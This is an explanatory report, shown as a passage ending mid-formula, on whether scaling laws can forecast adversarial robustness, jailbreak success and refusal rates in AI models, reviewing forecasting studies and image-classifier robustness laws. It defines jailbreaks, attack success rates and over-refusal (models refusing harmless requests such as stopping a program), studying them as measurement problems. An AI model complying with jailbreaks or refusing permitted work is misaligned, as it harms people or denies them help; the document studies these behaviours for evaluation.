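# Can scaling laws for benchmark accuracy predict the robustness and refusal behaviour of AI models?

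## What a scaling fit is, and what robustness and refusal measure

A scaling fit is a curve that relates some property of an AI model to the resources used to build it. Most papers call this a scaling law. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it to predict a larger model's score. The method matters most for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the largest are too expensive to train just to find out how good they are. OpenAI relied on the method when it built GPT-4. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, cite the company's argument that having some idea of a model's abilities before training would improve decisions about safety and deployment.

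Most scaling forecasts concern training loss, which is the error a model makes when it predicts text, or accuracy on a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers. A developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how easily someone can trick it, how often it will answer dangerous requests, and how often it will refuse harmless ones. These measures of robustness and refusal are rather different from accuracy, and that partly determines whether the same kind of curve can forecast them.

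### The power law for training loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten. Lower is better. The standard formula for how loss falls is a power law:

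L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, which researchers usually estimate as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a model's size is its number of parameters. A sets the scale of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies E with the loss of the best possible predictor, which is above zero because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word.

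*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fits this curve for a European project that builds open language models, and gets L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084). The second term is 1.27 at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.05 at 10^21 FLOPs, so the loss falls from 2.30 to 2.08. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the 1.030 floor by 0.82, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times the compute. The returns are small but very regular, which makes the curve useful for forecasting.

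Taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln A − α·ln C, a straight line, which is why papers plot these results on logarithmic axes. The line is straight only if E is correct. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor, E, can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. The floor is also hard to estimate from the data. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two different formulas to the same training runs and got floors of 1.42 and 1.03. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the power law as "a local empirical model".

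### From loss to accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. It is calculated from the same probabilities as the loss, but the calculation discards information. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator counts the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.030 and the most probable wrong answer 0.028, while a larger model gives them 0.040 and 0.045. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it scores 0 on the question and the small model scores 1.

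Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed answers, and fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers.

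When models score near chance, accuracy can hide differences between them. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. It found that every model scored within five questions of 24.2%, even though the underlying probabilities differed on all 2,000. Developers address such problems partly by fitting a second curve that predicts accuracy from loss.

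### Robustness, jailbreaks, harmful compliance and over-refusal

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct or permitted outputs when someone alters the input to make it fail. For example, a spammer might add a few odd words to an advertisement to get it past a spam filter. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on spam, film reviews and other tasks, and measured robustness by the attack success rate (ASR). Of the items a model classified correctly before the attack, ASR is the share it got wrong afterwards. If the other items were included, the rate could count mistakes that the model would have made without the attack.

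A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might disguise a request for an essay to get one from an AI homework tutor trained not to write pupils' essays. Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to keep refusing despite such attempts. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of forbidden requests on which the attack works.

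The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests, which need not be disguised, that a model answers with unsafe content. For the tutor, the harmless equivalent would be the share of plain requests for a finished essay that it answers by writing one.

Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. A low refusal rate on the unsafe prompts does not by itself show that a model complied harmfully, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still contain nothing dangerous. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore labels refusal and harm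 separately.

### What the scores depend on

Two laboratories that run the same benchmark on the same model under the same settings should get nearly the same accuracy, because the questions and answer key are fixed. An attack success rate isn't tied to a fixed set of questions and answers, so two laboratories may get different rates for the same model.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends on who is attacking it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, someone who can inspect a model's internals has more information to use in an attack than someone who can only send it messages.

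The attack success rate also depends on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, iterations or compute an attacker may use per item. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first attack counted as successful on a request if at least one of 392 responses was a success, while the second had only one response per request. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The two scores therefore could not establish which attack was better.

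Researchers must then determine whether each attack worked. This is trivial for a spam filter, but a chatbot requires a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed a case in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 0.50 and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge undercounts successes on one system and overcounts them on the other, the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60.

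Even the test items can differ between models. When Howe and colleagues tested chat models from the Qwen2.5 family, they attacked each model only with the harmful requests it had refused beforehand. The smallest model had refused about 56% of them and the largest 98%, so their attack success rates (ASRs) are measured on different sets of requests.

Refusal scores also depend on policy. A model learns to refuse mostly in post-training, the stage after the initial language-model training, when the developer chooses how cautious it should be. A model can refuse a larger share of unsafe requests because it recognises them better, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two causes with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If a model refuses a share H of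 unsafe requests and a share F of safe ones, its ability to tell them apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and its threshold for refusing is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A model with a lower c refuses more readily.

They ran 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The average threshold was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in every model. The models' ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less, and not consistently. The three most advanced models were tested on only about 30 requests each, so the evidence on them is weak. For example, a model with d′ = 2.4 would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the lower threshold, but 74% and 4% at the higher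 one. The system prompt changes neither the model's size nor its training compute, so a curve with only compute on its horizontal axis cannot account for the difference.

### Log-odds

A curve fitted to rates can predict impossible values, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 10%, 50% and 90%. A straight line through these points predicts 130% for the next model.

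The usual remedy is to convert each rate p into its log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1−p)). The three rates become −2.2, 0 and 2.2, and the line continues to 4.4, which converts back to 98.8%. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so going from 1% to 2% is a move of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is a move of only 0.04. That suits attack success, where a doubling from a very low rate can matter a lot. However, rates of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, and a test with few items can easily produce them. The conversion also keeps a straight line's predictions between 0 and 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that the data follow a straight line, which has to be checked against measurements.

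### The shapes a trend can take

A steady trend improves smoothly with scale and is the easiest to extrapolate. A flat trend does not change with scale. In inverse scaling, the property gets worse as models grow or use more compute. A U-shaped trend worsens and then recovers (or, if inverted, improves and then worsens). A sudden trend stays near the bottom until models reach some size, then jumps. These names describe the property, not the metric, so a steadily falling attack success rate (ASR) is a steady improvement in robustness.

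The last two shapes are not rare, and they are the most likely to mislead a forecaster because small models may give no sign of the turn. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). The rest showed inverse, non-monotonic, noisy, trendless or sudden changes. The shape can depend on the experimental set-up as well as the task. Performance on one question-answering task rose and then fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. A second task looked flat in one set of runs only because the models were too similar.

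### Correlation, fit and held-out prediction

Claims that some property "scales" rest on evidence of very different strength, and it helps to grade every case by the same three steps.

The weakest evidence is a correlation across existing models, in which bigger or newer models tend to score better or worse. Such a correlation is useful, but released models differ in size, training data and post-training all at once, so we can't tell from it which of these caused the difference in scores.

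A fit is an explicit curve with numbers estimated from data. A close fit can mislead. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) point out that a smaller error on the fitted points does not translate predictably into a smaller error on new ones. They also fitted the same formula to two different sets of four points from 14 measurements of loss. One curve nearly matched the fit to all 14, and the other was far from it. A poor fit can mislead too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible power law in small models when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

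The strongest evidence for a scaling fit is a held-out prediction, which forecasts the scores of models left out of the fit, ideally larger ones, and is then checked against their actual scores. The gap in compute between the fitted models and the target model matters. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of how often models solved problems were useful only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute.

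A held-out forecast should also be more accurate than the natural naive guess, which is that the next model will score the same as the last. Suppose three successive models have attack success rates of 40%, 38% and 37%, and the fourth has a rate of 36%. A curve that forecast 34% would be off by two points, while repeating 37% would be off by only one. Such guesses can be hard to beat. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that repeating the latest yearly score cut the average error by about a third compared with averaging all past scores, though it forecast the same models' scores on newer test questions, not the next model's score.

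Training loss passes this test comfortably, at least for short extrapolations. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted their curves on models of up to 0.98 billion parameters and forecast the loss of 1.7-billion-parameter models. Their better formula had a typical error of 0.0056. The formula implies that reusing the loss of the 0.98-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would have given an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, more than ten times as large.

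## Forecasting benchmark accuracy from training compute

Developers usually forecast accuracy by predicting a loss and then converting it into a score. Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 language model and published the result in 2024.

### Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8×10^25 FLOPs of training compute. Meta's researchers first trained much smaller models, of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. At each budget, they tried several sizes and estimated which would reach the lowest loss.

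They then fitted two curves. The compute-to-loss curve predicts task loss, which is a model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, not on general text. The loss-to-accuracy curve converts task loss into accuracy using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near chance for weak models, climbs, and levels off near 100%. To fit the sigmoid, the researchers added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models. Meta had trained Llama 2 on different data, so this step assumes that a given task loss leads to the same accuracy whatever the training data.

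"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" forecasts the flagship model's accuracy by using the compute-to-loss curve to predict its task loss, then using the sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy. The paper shows the result for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's performance. This forecast is a very long extrapolation, because the flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest model in the compute-to-loss fit.

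Meta's Llama 3 forecast is still rather thin evidence that training compute can predict benchmark accuracy. Meta did not quantify the forecast's error and showed only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, on which large models were already close to the maximum. After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% and the flagship scored 96.9%, so using the smaller model's score as the forecast would have been off by only about two percentage points.

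### The OLMo ladders, with a worked example

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two-step method more thoroughly on OLMo 2, a family of open models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training text. They used the ladder to forecast the accuracy of two larger target models on eight benchmarks. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

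Their compute-to-loss curve has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less can use the same compute and end up with different losses, and a formula with only compute in it would miss this. For the exam-style benchmark MMLU, the fitted formulas are:

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

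L is the task loss per byte of answer text. As L grows, accuracy falls towards 1 − 0.74, or 26%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

The larger target model has N = 1.32×10^10 parameters and is trained on D = 5×10^12 tokens, so its training compute is 6ND, or about 4×10^23 FLOPs. The parameter term is 0.179 and the token term is 0.090, so the predicted task loss is 0.179 + 0.090 + 0.45 = 0.719. The accuracy formula then gives a forecast of 1 − 0.74/1.62 = 0.54, or 54%.

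Judging by the errors the paper reports, the model actually scored about 51.5%, and the researchers' own forecast was 0.3 points off. The calculation above is further off because the published coefficients are rounded. Changing the exponent on N from 0.23 to 0.226, which also rounds to 0.23, lowers the forecast by about 1.5 points. Small errors in an exponent matter because the formula raises numbers in the billions to that power.

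Across all eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. The errors were about 2 points or less on MMLU and on three tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa). On ARC Challenge, the benchmark that Meta had forecast well, the errors were 10.4 and 11.1 points. Most of that error came from the compute-to-loss curve, which predicted a higher task loss than the large models had.

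Even so, the forecast for ARC Challenge was much more accurate than assuming that the 7-billion-parameter target would score the same as the largest ladder model. That assumption would have been off by more than 20 points, since the paper's figures imply that the ladder model scored about 40% and the target about 62%.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with the loss on general web text. This cut the errors on ARC Challenge to 0.9 and 2.5 points but raised those on HellaSwag from 1.2 and 2.1 points to 3.7 and 4.7. Neither version was best on every benchmark, and a developer has to choose between them before the large model exists.

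### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

In December 2025, a team at Apple argued that developers should skip the intermediate loss, because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a single formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers estimated the coefficients A and α separately for each benchmark. They note that OpenAI had earlier used a power law to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, based on models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

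In this invented example, a model scores 55% on a benchmark where guessing scores 25%. Its Q is (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40, and −ln Q is 0.92. If α is 0.2, ten times as much compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, which reduces it to 0.58. Q is then 0.56, and the forecast accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56, or 67%.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs with a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, then forecast the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison with two versions of the two-step method, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for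 the two-step versions.

The Apple result seems to contradict the OLMo work, in which a direct fit did far worse than the two-step one, with average errors above 30 points. The number of coefficients probably explains the difference. OLMo's direct formula had seven, estimated from the final results of just 16 models, and on one benchmark the fitted curve did not change with model size. The Apple formula has two, and the team had results from dozens of compute budgets. Skipping the intermediate loss therefore helps when there are enough runs and the formula is simple, and may well make predictions worse otherwise.

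### A learned predictor

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. They trained it on the records of 144 earlier training runs to learn what accuracy curves tend to look like. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies measured so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to each word in a sample of text. Given the first 20% of each new run, it forecast the rest with a mean error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, against 3.56 for logistic fits, which use the same kind of sigmoid as the two-step method.

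The researchers gave the logistic fits an advantage by supplying the model's true future loss. However, NeuNeu, unlike the logistic fits, could use the accuracies from the start of the run. Those accuracies explain most of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic fits, since a version of the network that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of it.

NeuNeu therefore solves an easier problem than the one Meta faced. It can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but only after the developer has used a fifth of the compute. It also estimates its own uncertainty, which few scaling fits do. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the actual accuracies contained 77.6%.

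### Evidence that accuracy trends are often irregular

The forecasts so far mostly concern benchmarks that researchers picked because they expected forecasting to work on them. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks and found predictable improvement in only 18. They counted improvement as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They also showed that a trend can change, or even reverse, because of choices unrelated to the models.

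One such choice is the validation data, the text on which researchers measure loss. The researchers compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which group looked better depended on which of the two sets of validation data they used. All these comparisons used the same models and the same benchmark answers, plotted against different measurements of loss.

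Task format is another factor, and it may explain why two research groups saw different trends on at least three of the ten benchmarks they shared. The groups' evaluation software differed in the number of answer options, the number of worked examples in each prompt, and whether the model saw the options or completed a text. One package also had a faulty answer key for Social IQa, which its makers later corrected.

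Trends that change direction are a more basic problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results Ian McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Jason Wei and colleagues reported the same year that some declines reverse in still larger models, producing a U-shaped trend. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% to 42% over three model sizes, a smooth curve fitted to those results will forecast a further fall, which will be wrong if accuracy rises in the next model. Hu and colleagues similarly criticise logistic fits for assuming that accuracy only rises and then levels off.

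*Small-Scale Experiments*, a more recent paper dated October 2026, is hopeful about forecasting loss but not accuracy. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. The curves extrapolated well if the researchers had tuned the training settings thoroughly. Small models need the most careful tuning. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, which distorts the curve.

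Longer extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Curves from separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely. This affected the choice of where to place a normalisation layer. One design performed better if both had the same loss floor, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own.

The 2026 paper also relies on other researchers' finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. Models trained on different data can differ in ability even at the same loss. The paper therefore recommends using loss to compare model designs, and it still describes accuracy fits as unreliable.

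### Why the optimistic and sceptical papers disagree

The forecasts with measured errors extrapolate quite different distances in compute. The table compares the target's compute with that of the largest run in the fit or, for NeuNeu, with the compute already used.

| Forecast | Extra compute | Benchmarks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 times | 1 | slight underestimate, no figure |
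| Bhagia and colleagues, two-step | about 80 and 200 times | 8 | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | up to 6.7 times | 12 | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues, learned | up to 5 times, within one run | 66 | 1.99 points |

The direct formula's error is low because it extrapolates much less far than the OLMo forecasts do, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. The OLMo team left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were too noisy. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks, including BoolQ and tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. Leaving out noisy benchmarks is reasonable if the aim is to build a useful forecasting tool, but the tool's average error is then a poor guide to its error on an arbitrary new task.

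The definition of success also differs. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its accuracy followed a sigmoid instead of a straight line, but under the two-step method accuracy should follow a sigmoid. Their 39% therefore somewhat understates the share of tasks a developer could forecast. But they sorted tasks by the shape of the trend and did not forecast any held-out models, so forecasts for even the 18 regular tasks might be inaccurate.

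Controlling the training recipe explains some of the rest. The OLMo and Apple teams used the same data and architecture for their small and large models. The reversals between C4 and RedPajama appear only in comparisons of models trained on different data, which a developer can avoid when forecasting its own next model. But irregular tasks were still common in the 2025 analysis even when the training and validation data stayed the same, so a fixed recipe does not make every task predictable.

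Together, the papers suggest that a developer who controls the training recipe can often forecast accuracy on a well-chosen benchmark to within a few points, but has to check each new benchmark before relying on the forecast.

### Conditions for a working accuracy fit

The successful forecasts had most of the following conditions in common. They give a standard for judging fits to robustness and refusal.

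- The small models and the target share a recipe, including the training data. When the Apple team trained models only on web text, accuracy on general questions still followed the formula, but accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at chance. (Researchers comparing models from different developers sometimes use a capability score instead of compute.)
- The small models score above chance. The Apple team ignored results less than 5 points above random guessing. The OLMo team scored each answer by its probability, because small models do no better than chance when they have to pick a letter from A to D. To forecast MMLU accuracy in the letter format, the team had to use results from the first quarter to half of the target models' own training.
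- The benchmark gives stable scores. In the OLMo work, the more a benchmark's task loss fluctuated near the end of a small model's training, the larger the forecast error tended to be (a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks). A developer can measure this before training the large model. Size helps as well: MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and OpenBookQA, which was harder to forecast, has 500.
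- The trend keeps the same shape between the small models and the target, which results from small models alone cannot guarantee.
- The extrapolation is not too long for the amount of data. When the OLMo team cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the smaller target's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.
- The questions, answer key, format and scoring rule stay the same for every model.
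- The forecast is for a model before post-training. Krajewski and colleagues warn that instruction training and training on human preferences can change accuracy, and that a fit might then need extra terms.

### Accuracy on one try and consistency over several

Even an accurate forecast of a model's average accuracy does not show how consistently the model will answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

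The researchers designed the exam to find weaknesses. They started each group with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random sample of easy questions. The drop was much larger for some of the other models. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

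Average accuracy doesn't measure how a model's mistakes are spread across repeated tries, so an accuracy fit would give the same forecast for two models that are each right 97% of the time, even if one is less consistent. If one model always fails the same 3% of questions and always answers the rest correctly, it gets all four of four tries right on 97% of questions. If the other has an independent 3% chance of failing any question on each try, it gets all four right on only 0.97^4, or about 88.5%, of questions.

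## Image and text classifiers under attack

Scaling fits for adversarial robustness are easiest to look for in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, because researchers can tell whether an attack worked without a judge model. The explicit fits come from image classifiers.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Most of the image work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard test, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. The score is robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) covers only the images that the model labels correctly without an attack. A model with 93.68%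 accuracy on clean (unattacked) images and 73.71% robust accuracy therefore has an ASR of (93.68 − 73.71)/93.68, or about 21%.

High accuracy on clean images does not protect a classifier from attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary image network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack.

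The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst permitted change δ to each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where no colour value changes by more than 8/255

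Here f is the classifier and L is its loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step that includes finding a near-worst δ for every image takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### A nearly flat power law

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 image classifiers with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the strength of the training attack, the length of training and whether the model also saw a million synthetic images. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each, and fitted a power law:

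robust accuracy = C × FLOPs^α, with α = 0.01

The fit explains about three quarters of the variation between the best models (R² = 0.76). It implies that ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise the best of these models from 60.14% to about 61.5%.

This law predicts very slow gains from compute, and it can't hold in general. Other groups had already reached 71%, which on this fit would take about ten million times the compute of the 60.14% model (or about 60,000 times with α = 0.015, the most that rounds to 0.01). Those groups had trained on as many as 50 million synthetic images, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that robustness scaled much better with synthetic data than without it. The flat curve probably reflects the training recipes they tried more than a limit on what compute can do.

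They also trained a statistical model on 70% of their runs to predict robust accuracy from a classifier's size and training recipe, and its predictions for the other 30% were close. But the held-out classifiers came from the same range of sizes and recipes as the rest, so this doesn't test extrapolation.

Debenedetti and colleagues failed to match an earlier result, which is a warning for anyone fitting such curves. Another group had reported 63.58% robust accuracy, but they got 59.92% with what they believed was the same recipe, even after carefully checking their code and settings. The gap of 3.7 points is more than twice the gain their law predicts from ten times the compute.

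### A law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, fitted a curve of the same form as the one for language-model loss. They trained eight sizes of model, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, their law is

L(N, D) = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L combines the losses on clean and attacked images. The law also corrects for the quality of the generated images, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is 0 for perfect images. It multiplies the 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16 and the 9.89 by (1 + FID)^(−0.28). The best generator had an FID of 1.65, which raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.56.

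The researchers converted loss (L) into accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which fitted their models closely (R² = 0.98). This is the two-step method that Meta used for Llama 3, applied to robustness.

Their most robust model provides a rough check on the law. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, using about 1.4×10^21 FLOPs, six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The parameter term is 0.059, the data term is 0.075 and the floor is 0.561, which gives a predicted loss of 0.695 and a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. That accuracy is for an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and under which models score about one point higher, so the forecast for AutoAttack is about 72.7%. The model scored 73.71%. Reusing the formula's score for the largest run in the fit would have been nearly four points off. The check is rough because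 the published coefficients are rounded and because the large model, unlike those in the fit, also trained on some real CIFAR-10 images.

Bartoldson and colleagues left images from two generators out when fitting the law, and it accurately predicted the losses of models trained on those images. The law also implied that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The team therefore trained a 79-million-parameter model on more images, using the same compute as a 267-million-parameter record-holder, and it scored 71.59% against the larger model's 70.69%. So a scaling law for robustness, much like one for accuracy, can work over a modest extrapolation when one team controls the training recipe.

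The law also predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy. With unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images, the loss would fall to 0.48, which converts to 89.8% robust accuracy. With images from the best available generator, the ceiling is about 84%. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, about 700 million times the compute of their best model. That would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 3,000 years.

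These long-range numbers are much less reliable than the short-range forecast. A second formula the researchers fitted to their runs has a floor of 0.52, which converts to 87%. Under the first formula, the largest run in the fit has a loss of about 0.73, so the ceiling depends on extending both the loss curve and the straight-line conversion well beyond the data.

### The human comparison

A ceiling of 90% may seem odd, since the attacks are supposed to leave the content of the picture intact. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. If people would have got all the others right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

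The researchers used the answers of human raters and GPT-4 to class 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed what they were labelled as. In some, the object had become unrecognisable, and in others people saw a different animal, such as a dog instead of a horse. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so part of the apparent limit on robustness comes from a fault in the test.

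The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The study used only three human raters, all members of the research team. The attacks were also aimed at the model, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

Salvatore and colleagues give another reason to doubt that robust networks are close to human vision. They estimated how many independent ways an image can vary while a network still confidently assigns it to a class. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. A network can therefore confidently classify pure noise as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the most robust remained far from the human range. A network could match the human score on the CIFAR-10 test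 and still confidently classify a vast number of images that no person would.

### Image results since 2024

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 models listed for this test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and the newest dated from 2024. The best had 75.28% robust accuracy, only 1.6 points above the best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. It is their network, modified with a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that simplifies a model's internal signals after training. Under the Bartoldson scaling law, the same gain from scaling would take about four times the compute.

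Making image models more robust also lowers their accuracy. Bunzel found that the 98 models scored an average of 7.6 points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A developer who forecasts only clean accuracy could therefore prefer a less robust model.

A newer fit covers models that mostly had no adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their attacks needed no access to the model and made changes that people could see, such as shifted colours or patterns laid over the picture. The average ASR followed

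ASR = 141.18 − 13.39·log10(parameters)

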